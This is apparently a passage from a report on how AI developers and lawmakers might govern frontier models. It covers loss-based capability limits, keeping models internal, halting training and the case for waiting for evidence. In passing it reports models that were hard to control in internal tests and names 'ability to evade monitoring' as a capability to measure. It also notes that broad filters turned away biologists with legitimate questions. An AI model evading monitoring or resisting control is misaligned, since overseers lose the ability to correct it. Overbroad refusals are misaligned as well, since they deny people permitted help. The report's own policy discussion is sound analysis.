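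### Agreed limits on capability

Another proposal is to limit how capable models become until people can supervise them better. Pachocki suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a replacement for monitoring chains of thought. Pachocki expects major new abilities as loss falls to around 0.7, but does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

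On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

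The attraction of a limit is that companies can obey it without knowing the risk. They stop at a measurable point because they can't measure what lies beyond. This works only if the measure tracks the danger, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic doubts that pretraining loss does so well enough on its own. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out Kaplan's three objections:

- Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a limit could stop the weaker of two models first. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, against 149 for o3.
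- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan nevertheless welcomes the proposal and wants to work on shared measures. He would also measure a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

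Even comparing companies' average loss per token can mislead, because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 20, the one that splits it into 10 tokens has an average loss of 2.0, and the one that splits it into 13 has an average of about 1.5. The second would seem much closer to the limit. Developers can correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble fairly easily.

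A limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the most advanced companies' models behave like open ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, and found that their capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models. Companies forced to rely on other methods might improve their models faster than that. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods they were not allowed to use, so capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. They still argue that a temporary delay would give people more time to prepare.

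### Keeping models inside the company, or stopping

Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who say the models have been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problems can be fixed. Others want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

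Outsiders can't check these accounts, but the sources are close to the evidence. Keeping a model inside the company would prevent misuse by the public, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and only a few companies would be able to use the most powerful systems directly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could delay releases.

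A halt to training would deal with internal risks from future models, but not from existing ones. It makes most sense to people who, like Collman and colleagues, consider a disaster likely and think no safeguard would work against a much smarter system. In the break-even formula, their probability estimate is high and their H is almost unlimited, so no commercial benefit could justify continuing. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny would see a halt as giving up new medicines and better cyber defence for very little. A company that stops alone may also fall behind. OpenAI says its pause in September had "a real competitive cost", and gives this as a reason for shared rules.

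### The case for waiting

Others think rules written ahead of the evidence do more harm than good. Amodei, who used to be closer to this view, says regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He adds that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws at first. Amodei now thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview prove that the risks are real.

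A sceptic could reply that the events of June support waiting. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a technique that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models. Defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access too. Fable 5's broad filters also sent biologists with legitimate questions to a weaker model. Harms like these are easy to overlook because nobody records which discoveries were delayed.

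The argument for waiting for evidence is strongest when harms are limited and appear quickly, because society can learn from them before they do much damage. It is weak for irreversible harms, because the evidence would come only when the harm occurred. Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Lawmakers could try to escape it by specifying in advance what evidence would trigger stricter rules. They would then be setting thresholds themselves and, like the companies, would have to decide what counts as crossing one and what to do if the test results are inconclusive.
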